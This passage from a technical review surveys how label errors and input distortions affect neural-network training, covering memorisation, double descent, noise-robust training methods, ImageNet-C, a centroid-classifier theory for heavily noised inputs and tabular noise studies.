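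At α = 10, the CIFAR-10 network still had about 100,000 correctly labelled training examples. Flipping 82% of the original 50,000 labels would have left about 9,000 correct. The 85% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well the network would do if trained on a fixed set of 50,000 images with the same share of wrong labels.

The MNIST requirements allow a rough estimate for a dataset of fixed size. At α = 10, a set of 60,000 examples would include about 5,500 clean ones, more than the 2,000 needed for 90% accuracy. At α = 50, about 1,200 would be clean, far fewer than the 10,000 needed. The 60,000 examples should be enough for 90% accuracy with 82% of the labels wrong, but not with 88% wrong.

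The estimate fits Baygorrea and Gomes's results better than the opening comparison suggests. Their simpler network still peaked at 86.3% accuracy with 80% of the labels flipped. Its low final accuracies, such as the 65.9%, came only after it had memorised the wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues' steep curve also comes from networks that had fitted every training label.

Rolnick and colleagues chose the best learning rate at each noise level, which probably also flattened their curves. They acknowledge that clean labels always give better results than the same number of noisy ones, that testing still requires expert-checked labels, and that their conclusions do not cover errors chosen by an adversary.

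### Patterns first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks memorise real data the way they must memorise random labels. They trained a small network for one epoch from each of 100 random starts and recorded which examples it got right. With real data, the network consistently got many examples right and others wrong across starts. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. If the network had only been memorising, all the real examples should have been about equally hard, so it was probably using patterns that many of them share.

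They then replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10 with random ones. Accuracy on clean validation images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, and then fell. More noise lowered both the peak and the final accuracy.

To see what changed after the peak, Arpit and colleagues measured how complicated the network's class boundaries were. For each validation image, they searched for a change of at most 0.3 per pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, that would make the network predict a different class. When the boundaries are simple, few images lie this close to them. The share of such images rose greatly as the network went from learning the classes to fitting the wrong labels, and was higher for noisier datasets.

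Baygorrea and Gomes followed the mislabelled images themselves. After five epochs, their network had matched at most 3% of the wrong labels, and it assigned most mislabelled digits to their true classes:

| MNIST labels flipped | Mislabelled digits classified correctly at epoch 5 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 96.3% |
| 40% | 95.7% |
| 60% | 93.8% |
| 80% | 82.8% |

The network had seen only wrong labels for the mislabelled digits, so it must have learned their classes from the other digits. Memorisation of the wrong labels was half complete between epochs 18 and 23. By epoch 200, the network gave the wrong label it was trained on for 96% to 98% of the mislabelled digits.

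Arpit and colleagues found that wider networks did better on MNIST with noisy examples, possibly because the extra width let them fit the noise without disturbing what they had learned from the real data. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, width made no clear difference.

Arpit and colleagues also compared ways of slowing memorisation by training networks with various strengths of dropout, weight decay and added noise, once on real CIFAR-10 labels and once on fully random ones. Dropout was the most effective at hindering the memorisation of random labels without reducing accuracy on the real task, especially when combined with training on slightly altered images chosen to fool the network. Zhang and colleagues had found that regularisation often fails to prevent memorisation, but Arpit and colleagues found that it can at least slow it, which helps if training stops in time.

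Later work based a training method on this order of learning. Liu and colleagues (2020) named the first phase early learning, and it became a standard argument for stopping training early. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reviews this research and describes a 2022 experiment in which BERT, a pretrained language model, was trained with noisy labels to find names in text. BERT went through phases of fitting, settling and memorisation, and its internal features for the mislabelled examples drifted during memorisation. Recent image experiments have shown the same pattern. In *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026), ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with several rates of symmetric noise all improved at first and eventually fitted nearly all of the recorded labels. The networks trained with more noise ended with lower clean-test accuracy.

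Small language models can memorise wrong answers in arithmetic training data without losing the rule they have learned. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), some of the training sums had wrong answers, such as 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. By step 4,000, the models gave the correct answers to nearly all of these sums, although they had seen only the wrong ones. They then memorised the wrong answers, but still solved new sums almost perfectly at the end of training.

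The order can reverse. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models memorised wrong answers to arithmetic problems faster than right ones, and the difference was largest at low noise rates. The models quickly reached 100% training accuracy, but their accuracy on new problems improved significantly only later. Stopping training once they had fitted the training labels would have kept them from learning the rule.

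### The network size at which label noise hurts most

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 4,000 epochs each, flipping up to 20% of the labels once before training. As the width increased, test error showed double descent, with its peak at the width where the network could just fit all the training labels.

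On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, the test error levelled off around that width. Adding wrong labels turned the plateau into a peak, which grew taller and moved towards wider networks as the noise increased. On CIFAR-100 there was a peak even without added noise.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the position of the peak using the effective model complexity of a training procedure, which they define as the largest number of examples it can fit with close to zero training error. This number depends on the network, the length of training and the labels. Wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones, so they lower the effective complexity, and a network needs more weights to fit the same 50,000 images. Data augmentation moves the peak to wider networks for the same reason.

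Their explanation for its height is informal. A network that can only just fit the training set has essentially one way to do it, so forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels distorts its predictions everywhere. A much wider network can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that still works well on new images. Theorists have proved a version of this for linear models, but not for deep networks.

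Longer training has a similar effect to greater width. For a large network with label noise, test error fell, rose as the network approached a perfect fit to the training data, and then fell again. With 10% of the labels wrong, training to the end could give a lower error than stopping at the early minimum. Medium-sized networks, which only just reached a perfect fit, had a single minimum in test error and did best with early stopping. Small networks never fitted the wrong labels and kept improving.

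When convolutional networks were trained to the end on data with 20% label noise, adding images improved the small and large ones but not those near the peak. An accuracy curve for one network size may not hold for another, even on the same data.

Nakkiran and colleagues note that optimal early stopping usually removes the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that this may be why double descent generally does not appear in studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size. Nakkiran and colleagues also doubt that label noise is essential to the effect, and regard flipped labels as a convenient way to make a task harder. If the wrong labels followed a hidden rule that was too complicated for the network to learn, an ideal classifier could predict all of them, but the network's error would peak in the same way.

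### Recent accuracy curves

Two recent experiments measured accuracy on versions of CIFAR-100 at several noise rates. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, trained a small 20-layer network, ResNet-20, from scratch. They replaced each selected label with another from the same group of five related classes. *LiLAW* (2025) used symmetric noise and a linear probe, which trains only a single linear layer on top of a pretrained network.

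| Labels flipped | ResNet-20 from scratch | Linear probe on a pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.8% | 80.9% |
| 10% | 66.3% | 79.4% |
| 20% | 65.2% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 64.0% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 62.6% | 75.9% |

With 40% of labels wrong, the ResNet-20 lost 6.2 points of accuracy and the linear probe lost about 5. Both losses are small, but probably for different reasons. The probe has few adjustable weights, and its features were learned without the wrong labels. *LiLAW* notes that retraining the whole pretrained network leads to severe overfitting to the noise. A ResNet-20 has only about 270,000 weights, so it may have been too small to memorise many wrong labels in the 50 epochs that Shi and colleagues used. They also tuned the training settings, including the learning rate and the number of epochs.

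Pretraining without labels also helps. *Pre-train to Gain* (2025) pretrained networks for 100 epochs to recognise altered copies of the same image, then trained them on the noisy labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Clean-test accuracy rose at every noise rate, and the gain grew with the noise. Moderate pretraining provided most of the benefit. In *Balancing Accuracy, Calibration, and Efficiency in Active Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), larger vision transformers beat smaller ones on the same two datasets, even with moderate to high symmetric noise. Swin transformers, a variant that compares patches within small windows, were less robust at every noise rate.

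Some pretrained models can classify images without any training on the new labels. CLIP, for example, learns from captioned images and can match a photograph to a class name. Flipped labels cannot lower the accuracy of this zero-shot prediction, so it is a useful baseline. In *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP had moderate zero-shot accuracy on every dataset, but methods that adjusted its text prompts using noisy labels, with some protection against the errors, were more accurate.

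How well a language model tolerates wrong labels depends heavily on how many weights the new training can change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the pretrained weights and trains only small added matrices. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 finding that LoRA and similar methods are generally more robust than retraining every weight when 20% to 60% of the labels are wrong, because the small matrices can memorise less. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* (2026) supports this by proving a limit on how many mislabelled examples such matrices can fit. It also proves that they learn the clean patterns before they memorise the noise.

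### Choosing examples by their loss

Training methods can also exploit the head start of the clean patterns. Early in training, a network assigns most mislabelled images to their true classes, so their recorded labels have a high loss. The small-loss hypothesis, which *ChronoSelect* (2025) traces to Arpit and colleagues, is that examples with a consistently low loss are probably correctly labelled. Many methods train mainly on those. Co-teaching, which Han and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses two networks and works as follows when 40% of the labels are wrong:

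1. Start two networks from different random weights and train both on the noisy data, keeping every example at first.
2. In each batch of, say, 128 images, let each network calculate the loss of every image and rank the images by it.
3. Over the first epochs, gradually lower the share that each network selects from 100% to 60%, the expected share of correct labels. Each then selects the 77 images with the smallest losses.
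4. Update each network only on the images that the other one selected. The networks make different mistakes, so one is less likely to reinforce its own errors.

Ranking images by loss works well for symmetric noise. Suppose a network's outputs for a clear photograph match the label probabilities for ten classes and 40% noise. It gives the true class a probability of 0.6 and each wrong class 0.044. A correct label then has a loss of 0.5 and a wrong one a loss of 3.1, so they are easy to tell apart. Under pair noise, the one possible wrong label has a probability of 0.4 and a loss of 0.9, so ordinary variation between images can hide the difference. Small-loss selection can also discard correctly labeled but unusual images, and it needs an estimate of the noise rate.

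*Rethinking Noise-Robust Training for Frozen Vision Foundation Models* (2026) compared training methods on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which some classes are much rarer than others. It trained classifiers on features from DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. Co-teaching scored 50.5% with 40% symmetric noise but only 35.1% with 40% asymmetric noise, where it was significantly worse than ordinary training with cross-entropy. Early-learning regularisation, which holds a network close to its own earlier predictions, was the best method under symmetric noise at 55.6%, but a method that relies on agreement between predictions was the best under asymmetric noise.

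Shi and colleagues use a softer form of selection. For each image, they subtract the highest probability among the other classes from the probability of the recorded label. This margin is usually positive for correct labels and negative for wrong ones. In every batch, they set a cut-off so that a chosen share of the margins, such as 15%, fall below it. They then add a term to the loss that rewards larger margins and gives little weight to images below the cut-off. On CIFAR-100 with 20% of the labels wrong, more than 78% of the images below the cut-off were mislabelled once training had settled. With a 15% cut-off, that is roughly three in five of all the wrong labels. The ordinary loss still includes every image, so the wrong labels keep some influence.

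With 40% noise, the extra term raised the ResNet-20's accuracy from 62.6% to 64.8%, recovering about a third of the 6.2 points lost to noise. It also raised accuracy with clean labels by 0.6 points. Generalized cross-entropy, a loss that tolerates noise better but is harder to train with, lost only 3.5 points as noise increased, falling from 62.8% to 59.3%. However, it was less accurate than ordinary cross-entropy at every noise level, including 40%. For the linear probe, *LiLAW*'s method of weighting examples by their apparent difficulty raised accuracy at 40% noise from 75.9% to 76.8%, about as much as lowering the noise rate by ten percentage points.

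*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that its loss, designed for noisy labels, reached 83.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the last epoch with 60% symmetric noise, against 80.4% for the best competing loss. *Why LoRA Resists Label Noise* compares its own method, which also tries to detect which labels are wrong, with two other methods of training with noisy labels. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, its method was 91.5% accurate, compared with 90.3% and 89.0% for the other two. The same method was also the most accurate of those compared on CIFAR-10, but reached only 47.4%. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a method that corrects each label using the labels of similar texts, with an average gain of about 7 points for a BERT classifier.

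## Distorting a known share of the inputs

Researchers who study input noise can distort the training images, the test images or both, and each design answers a different question:

| Training images | Test images | What the accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Distorted | How well a network trained on good images handles damaged ones |
| Distorted | Clean | How much bad training images harm the network |
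| Distorted | Distorted | Whether bad training images prepare the network for damaged ones |

Only designs that distort the training images measure the effect of bad training data. Distorting only the test images leaves the network unchanged, so a low score shows that it never learned to recognise objects in damaged pictures, but not how training on such pictures would have affected it.

### Clean training images and distorted test images

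*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of this kind. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of distortion to the ImageNet validation images: three of pixel noise, four of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital effects such as JPEG compression. Each kind has five levels of severity, so every photograph appears in 75 distorted versions.

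Some distortions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, often hides an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on one scale, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's error rates by those of AlexNet. For distortion c, with E for the network's error rate, A for AlexNet's and the numbers 1 to 5 for the severities, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

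The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 distortions. A relative version first subtracts the clean error rate from each of the ten error rates, so it compares only the errors that the distortion adds.

Suppose a network has error rates of 35%, 45%, 55%, 65% and 75% in fog, and AlexNet has 55%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 85%. The sums are 275 and 350, so the corruption error is 275/350, or 79%. If their error rates on clean images are 24% and 44%, fog adds 155 points to the network's total and 130 to AlexNet's, and the relative corruption error is 155/130, or 119%. The network makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does, but fog reduces its accuracy more.

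Hendrycks and Dietterich found this pattern in real networks:

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

ResNet-50 made far fewer errors than AlexNet on distorted images because it made fewer errors on all images, but it lost slightly more accuracy to distortion. DenseNets and ResNeXts, which combine features from more layers or parallel branches, lost less, and larger versions lost less than smaller ones.

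These scores are meaningful only if the network has not trained on the same distortions, so Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 kinds and ask anyone who does to report it. They supply four other distortions for adjusting settings.

The rule is now hard to follow because large models train on photographs collected from the web. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web images, and easily found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures that resembled those in ImageNet-C. Testing a LAION-trained model on ImageNet-C is therefore closer to the design in which both the training and test sets are distorted, with an unknown share of distorted training images. On a 16-class version of ImageNet-C, the average accuracy of the models they tested stayed near or above 60% even as the distortions became more severe.

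Li and colleagues built six artificial distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. The same models lost accuracy much faster on these. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) found in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* that human observers who saw each image for a fifth of a second beat three leading networks on nearly all of twelve distortions. But in the 2025 test, the best models matched or beat the best of 19 observers on most of the new distortions.

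In *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering the internal features of image models, CLIP still lost accuracy visibly on the old benchmark, starting at severity level three for Gaussian noise and level four for shot noise, the random variation from counting few particles of light. Only these two distortions lowered accuracy consistently across different networks. The experimenters left out level five because it often hides the object, which makes the correct label impossible to recover.

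### Distorting some of the CIFAR-10 training images

The study by Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center covers all three designs with one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. They distorted from 0% to 100% of the training images with Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise or Gaussian blur, each at three strengths. They tested each trained network on clean images and on images that all had the same distortion at the same strength as in training.

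The strongest salt-and-pepper noise turns a fifth of the pixels black or white. A network trained only on clean images classified about 25% of the noisy test images correctly. When 10% to 20% of the training images had the same noise, accuracy on the noisy test images rose to about 91%. Accuracy on clean test images fell from about 92% to about 91% as the share of noisy training images rose.

Adding noise only to the test images reduced accuracy by about 67 points, while adding the same noise only to the training images reduced it by about one point.

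A likely reason for the first figure is that the early layers of a convolutional network detect edges and textures in small patches. With a fifth of the pixels ruined, a patch of three by three pixels is intact only 13% of the time (0.8 to the ninth power). Training on only clean images doesn't teach a network to ignore isolated black and white dots. The network may not need many noisy images to learn this, because each one contains about 205 ruined pixels. If 10% of the 45,000 training images are noisy, every pass through the data includes more than 900,000 ruined pixels.

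Blur reduced accuracy more. With the strongest blur, a network trained on clean images classified about 20% of the blurred test images correctly. Blurring 10% to 20% of the training images raised accuracy on blurred test images to more than 80% for the strongest blur and about 90% for the two milder ones. As the share of blurred training images rose, accuracy on clean images fell by around 20% for the two stronger blurs but stayed at about 92% for the mildest.

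Gaussian noise fell between the two. At the lowest strength, clean accuracy was fairly stable whatever the share of noisy images, but at the two higher strengths it declined as the share grew. Making as few as 5% of the training images noisy greatly improved accuracy on noisy test images. Preliminary runs with salt-and-pepper noise on 40% of the pixels, and with blur twice as wide, gave broadly similar results.

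For someone with a flawed dataset, accuracy on clean images matters most, and it falls only slightly as long as the damaged images are a minority. When 10% of the images are distorted, about 40,500 clean images remain, and Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues report little effect on clean accuracy for any of the three distortions. The large losses occur when most or all of the images have lost their fine detail.

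### When training and test images have different distortions

The large gains on noisy test images depend on the match between the training and test sets. Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet photographs sorted into 16 broad classes, such as "dog" and "boat". Some networks were trained on one kind of distortion, some on uniform noise (a random amount from a fixed range added to each pixel) plus one other kind, and some on every kind but one.

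Networks consistently beat human observers on the distortions they had trained on, but did very badly on others. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than guessing among the 16 classes (6.25%) when tested on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people. Training on uniform noise did not help with salt-and-pepper noise either. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe a similar result from 2016, in which training on one type of blur was not enough for a network to cope with others.

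Li and colleagues measured the effect of a match on a much stronger model. They took a large vision transformer that had learned from two billion captioned web images, then trained it further on about 336,000 ImageNet photographs with their six artificial distortions:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% |
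| Brightness checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Clean | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Li and colleagues trained on the damaged images to show that they still contain enough information to be classified. They do not recommend this training as a way to make models robust, since the model may have learned tricks that work only for these six distortions. It also lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.6 points.

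Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) tested the most complete grid of training and test distortion levels in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*. They used MNIST and replaced each pixel, with probability p, by a random shade between black and white. They trained 20 networks at each of 21 values of p and tested every network at 81 values. They generated new noise each time a network saw a training image.

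For every level of test noise, networks were most accurate when they had trained with about the same level of noise. For test digits with half their pixels replaced, the best training digits also had about half their pixels replaced, and for clean test digits, clean training digits were best. But whatever noise a network had trained on, it was most accurate on clean digits, even if its training data included almost none. If the test noise is unknown, Tahmassebpur and colleagues suggest training with about 65% of the pixels replaced, which gave the highest accuracy averaged over all levels of test noise.

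### Training on images with most pixels replaced

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also varied the training noise while keeping the test images clean. They trained small, fully connected networks, with three hidden layers of 128 units and about 135,000 weights, on MNIST and two datasets of the same format, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). In these experiments each image kept the same noise throughout training, as it would in a flawed dataset, and the results are averages over 100 noisy copies of each dataset.

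With 75% of the pixels in the training images replaced, a person can barely recognise the images, but the networks still classified 80% to 90% of clean MNIST digits correctly and 70% to 80% of the images in the other two datasets. With 80% replaced, accuracy was about 70% or more on all three datasets. It fell to 10%, the level of random guessing, only as the share of replaced pixels approached 100%.

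The random pixels that Zhang and colleagues used to test memorisation contain no usable picture, whereas an MNIST digit with 80% of its pixels replaced keeps about 157 of its 784 original pixels. The network gets no information about which pixels are original, their positions differ from image to image, and no single training image is of much use.

### How averages survive the noise

Tahmassebpur and colleagues explain the result with a theory of very wide networks. Suppose a training step raises a network's score for "dog" on one photograph. The same change of weights also alters the score on every other photograph. The neural tangent kernel, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures this side effect for a pair of inputs x and x′:

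Θ(x, x′) = Σ (∂f(x)/∂w) × (∂f(x′)/∂w), summed over all weights w

In an infinitely wide network, training barely moves any single weight, so the kernel stays the same from start to finish. With a squared-error loss, this makes it possible to write down the trained network's score for class i on a new image x* without training it:

fᵢ(x*) = Σₐ Σ_b Θ(x*, a) × Θ⁻¹(a, b) × yᵢ(b)

Here a and b run over the training images, yᵢ(b) is 1 if image b has label i and 0 otherwise, and Θ⁻¹ is the inverse of the table of kernel values between all pairs of training images. The score is a weighted vote in which training images that resemble x* have more influence, and the inverse corrects for training images that resemble one another.

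The formula becomes much simpler when the training images are heavily distorted. Let ε = 1 − p be the share of pixels left intact, d the number of pixels, N the number of training images and C the number of classes. All images and the noise are scaled to mean 0 and variance 1.

1. In a fully connected network, the kernel depends on the images only through their overlaps. The overlap of two images is the product of their values at each pixel, averaged over the d pixels.
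2. A clean test image and a distorted training image share only the surviving pixels. Their overlap is therefore on average ε times what it would have been without noise. The replaced pixels add a random error of about 1/√d.
3. For two distorted training images, a pixel contributes only if it survives in both, so their average overlap shrinks by ε². At ε = 0.03 that is a factor of about 0.001. All training images then look equally unrelated to one another, and the inverse gives each the same weight.
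4. The score for class i is therefore proportional to the sum of the test image's overlaps with all the training images of that class.

To leading order, with m̄ᵢ as the average of the clean training images in class i and m̄ as the average of all of them, the result is

fᵢ(x*) ≈ constant + B × ε × (N/C) × overlap(x*, m̄ᵢ − m̄) + A × √(N/(C × d)) × ξᵢ

where ξᵢ is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The average m̄ᵢ is the centroid of the class, and the class whose centroid overlaps most with the test image gets the highest score, apart from the random term. For the digit 0, the centroid is a blurry ring. The network never sees a clean image, yet its rule depends on the averages of the clean ones.

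When the inputs are close to pure noise, the training images are interchangeable, so each deeper layer multiplies the small remaining differences in the overlaps by the same factor for every image. The number of layers, the type of unit and the kind of noise (additive or replaced pixels) affect only the constants A and B.

In an invented example of this averaging, a clean test digit has an overlap of 0.5 with the clean images of its own class and 0.2 with those of another class. When 3% of the pixels survive, these overlaps shrink to 0.015 and 0.006, so the right class leads by only 0.009 per training image. The random error for an MNIST image is about 1/√784, or 0.036, four times as large. With 400 images per class, the differences add up to 3.6, while the random errors partly cancel and total about 0.7.

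The signal grows in proportion to ε × N/C and the random term in proportion to √(N/(C × d)). Dividing one by the other and squaring gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ ε² × d × N/C

If the share of surviving pixels falls by half, the network needs four times as many examples per class, or images with four times as many pixels, to compensate. Larger images help even if they contain no more detail, because each extra pixel has its own independent noise. Tahmassebpur and colleagues checked the formula by enlarging MNIST digits to up to 64 × 64 pixels and training on 1,000 to 4,000 of them, with 97% of the pixels replaced. On logarithmic axes, the measured ratio rose with N × d along a line with a slope of 1.03, compared with the predicted slope of 1.

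Under this theory, a network can fit every noisy training image perfectly and still classify well. The formula for the trained score returns exactly the right label for each of these images. The network memorises the specks too, but they do little harm because they have almost no overlap with a clean test image.

### How well the centroid rule fits

The main test used networks with 2,048 units per layer, trained on 4,000 images with between 90% and 100% of the pixels replaced. Tahmassebpur and colleagues found that the average scores of 5,000 networks at 97% noise matched the centroid formula almost exactly on all three datasets. The formula also reproduced the fall in accuracy as the noise increased from 90% to 100%. It fitted about as well for deeper networks and for Gaussian noise, and four types of unit gave very similar accuracies.

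For this comparison, they fitted three numbers to the networks' outputs instead of calculating them from the theory: one for the strength of the centroid signal, one for the constant and one for the random term. The test shows that the scores vary from image to image as the centroid rule predicts, and that one set of fitted numbers works for all images and noise levels. It does not show that the theory can predict a given network's accuracy without fitting.

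Below about 90% noise, the networks became more accurate than the rule, and their advantage grew as the noise decreased. The result of 70% accuracy with 80% of the pixels replaced is therefore outside the range in which the explanation is accurate. A network at that noise level probably still relies partly on class averages, but it has also learned something that the formula leaves out. Tahmassebpur and colleagues suggest that further terms in the expansion could describe it.

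The test also differs from the original experiment, which used narrower networks, cross-entropy loss and images without the special scaling. The scaling matters to the theory because without it the constant B could in principle be negative, and the network would then predict the class that the test image resembles least.

### Small input noise as a smoothness penalty

By the early 1990s, engineers had noticed that adding a little random noise to the inputs during training can improve a network's accuracy on new data. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that this is the same as training on clean inputs with an extra penalty on steep changes in the output.

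The derivation is short for a network with one input x, one output y(x), a target t and the squared loss ½(y − t)². Every time the example appears, the experimenter adds a new random number ξ to x, with mean 0 and a small variance η². A Taylor expansion approximates the output near x from its slope y′ and its curvature y″ at x:

y(x + ξ) ≈ y + ξy′ + ½ξ²y″

Putting this into the loss and dropping all powers of ξ above the second gives

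½(y − t)² + ξ(y − t)y′ + ½ξ²(y′)² + ½ξ²(y − t)y″

Now average over the noise. The second term disappears because ξ is 0 on average, and ξ² becomes η²:

½(y − t)² + ½η²(y′)² + ½η²(y − t)y″

The last term is negligible for the best network. Without noise, the best output at each x is the average of the targets there, so y − t averages to zero. The noise shifts the best output only by order η², so the last term is of order η⁴. This leaves the ordinary loss plus ½η²(y′)².

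With many inputs and outputs, the penalty is half of η² times the sum of the squared slopes of every output with respect to every input. It is therefore larger for a network that reacts strongly to a small change in any one pixel, and doubling the standard deviation of the noise quadruples it. Bishop's version for cross-entropy divides each squared slope by y(1 − y), where y is the output probability. This multiplies the penalty by 4 at an output of 0.5 and by about 100 at 0.99, so the penalty is largest for confident outputs that are still changing quickly. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) gives a compact form of the same result, in which the extra term is proportional to the total curvature of the cost.

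A preference for smooth functions suits photographs, because a photograph of a dog still shows a dog when each pixel changes slightly. It also resembles Arpit and colleagues' finding that class boundaries became more complicated as the network memorised wrong labels.

Bishop's result fits noise added as a training aid better than noise in a flawed dataset. The derivation averages over the noise around each example, which is accurate when the noise is redrawn each time the example is shown. In a flawed dataset each image has one fixed pattern of noise, so the averaging can only happen across different images, and there must be enough of them that each has close neighbours with different noise. A network that can memorise 50,000 images can fit each noisy image exactly and avoid much of the penalty.

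Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues attribute their gains to this kind of regularisation, but their results only weakly support this. A smoothness penalty that improved generalisation should also have raised accuracy on clean test images, but with salt-and-pepper noise that accuracy fell by about a percentage point. The derivation also assumes small changes, whereas the noise turned a fifth of the pixels black or white. In experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise did not transfer to uniform noise, which suggests instead that a network learns to handle the particular damage it sees.

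### Photographs, convolutional networks and blur

The centroid rule works only if the class averages differ enough to tell the classes apart. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so the average 0 looks like a ring and the average 1 like a bar. In CIFAR-10, dogs face in all directions against varied backgrounds, and the average dog photograph is a brownish smudge much like the average cat. Networks trained on photographs with 80% of their pixels replaced would probably do much worse than the 70% on clothing and handwriting. Tahmassebpur and colleagues say that accuracy depends on how well the class averages separate, and they make no claim about every dataset.

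All their networks were fully connected. They expect the argument to extend to other designs whose very wide versions have a kernel with the same symmetry, but they did not test any. The German Aerospace Center study used a convolutional network on photographs, but it replaced at most 40% of the pixels, which is below the range the theory covers.

Both explanations also require noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Specks fall in different places in every image, so their effects cancel when the network combines many images. Blur removes the same fine detail from every image it touches, so adding more blurred photographs does not restore it. This would explain why blur lowers accuracy on clean test images so much. The evidence is weak, because the three distortions in that study have no common scale of strength. The experimenters took the settings for blur and salt-and-pepper noise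 from earlier work, and chose those for Gaussian noise so that the damage looked comparable.

Real damage can also depend on the class, which the theory excludes. Suppose that most of the dog photographs in a collection come from one camera with a column of dead pixels. The column then appears in the average dog image, and a network may learn to use it to recognize dogs. More photographs from the same camera would strengthen this false clue. A network that relied on the column would lose accuracy on clean test images, which lack it, even though every training label was correct.

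## Label errors and input distortions compared and combined

Most researchers who injected both kinds of error into the same data concluded that wrong labels do more harm than damaged inputs. They usually compared equal percentages of wrong labels and damaged inputs, but the two percentages do not measure the same thing. In practice the errors also occur together, because a damaged photograph is easier to mislabel than a clear one.

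### Experiments on tables of records

Older comparisons used small tables and learners other than deep networks. Zhu and Wu (2004) worked mainly with C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which classify a record through a series of tests on its columns. They added errors to the labels or the input columns, in the training data, the test data or both. According to Hasan and Chu's *Noise in Datasets* (2022), Zhu and Wu found that accuracy fell linearly as input noise increased, and that removing mislabelled records was likely to improve the classifier. Frénay and Verleysen cite two earlier studies as showing that label noise is potentially more harmful than input noise.

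Nettleton, Orriols-Puig and Fornells (2010), in *A study of the effect of different types of noise*, compared four learners on 13 two-class datasets of 150 to 768 records each. Naive Bayes treats each column as independent evidence. The others were C4.5, a support vector machine, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with one neighbour, which is the copier described earlier. For input noise, they replaced a share of the values in every column with random numbers from that column's range. Accuracy on clean test data was:

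| Learner | No added errors | 10% input noise | 10% label setting | 50% input noise | 50% label setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 90.1% | 89.2% | 86.9% | 88.1% | 68.2% |
| C4.5 | 89.3% | 90.1% | 89.1% | 86.3% | 54.0% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.8% | 89.0% | 86.2% | 82.3% | 60.5% |
| Support vector machine | 87.2% | 87.4% | 86.6% | 84.8% | 39.4% |

The learners lost between 2 and 9 points of accuracy when half the input values were replaced, and between 22 and 48 points at the 50% label noise setting.

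Nettleton and colleagues flipped labels only in the larger class, each with the stated probability. That class held about 70% of the records on average, so the 50% setting made only about 35% of all labels wrong, all in the same direction. A typical record from the larger class was then equally likely to have either label, and any doubt about its true class made the smaller class's label more likely. Always predicting the smaller class would have scored about 30%, not far below the support vector machine's 39%. SCI2S uses a similar one-way scheme in its public collection of noisy datasets, relabelling some records of the largest class as the second largest.

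The gap between label errors and input noise also depends on the score used. Nettleton and colleagues also calculated the geometric mean of the accuracies on the two classes, which is low for any learner that does badly on one of them. Averaged over the four learners, it was 75.2% without added errors, 63.2% with 50% input noise and 49.0% at the 50% label setting. Label errors still reduced performance more, but by 14 points on this score instead of about 30. At the 10% settings there was almost no difference, with 74.5% for input noise and 75.4% for label noise.

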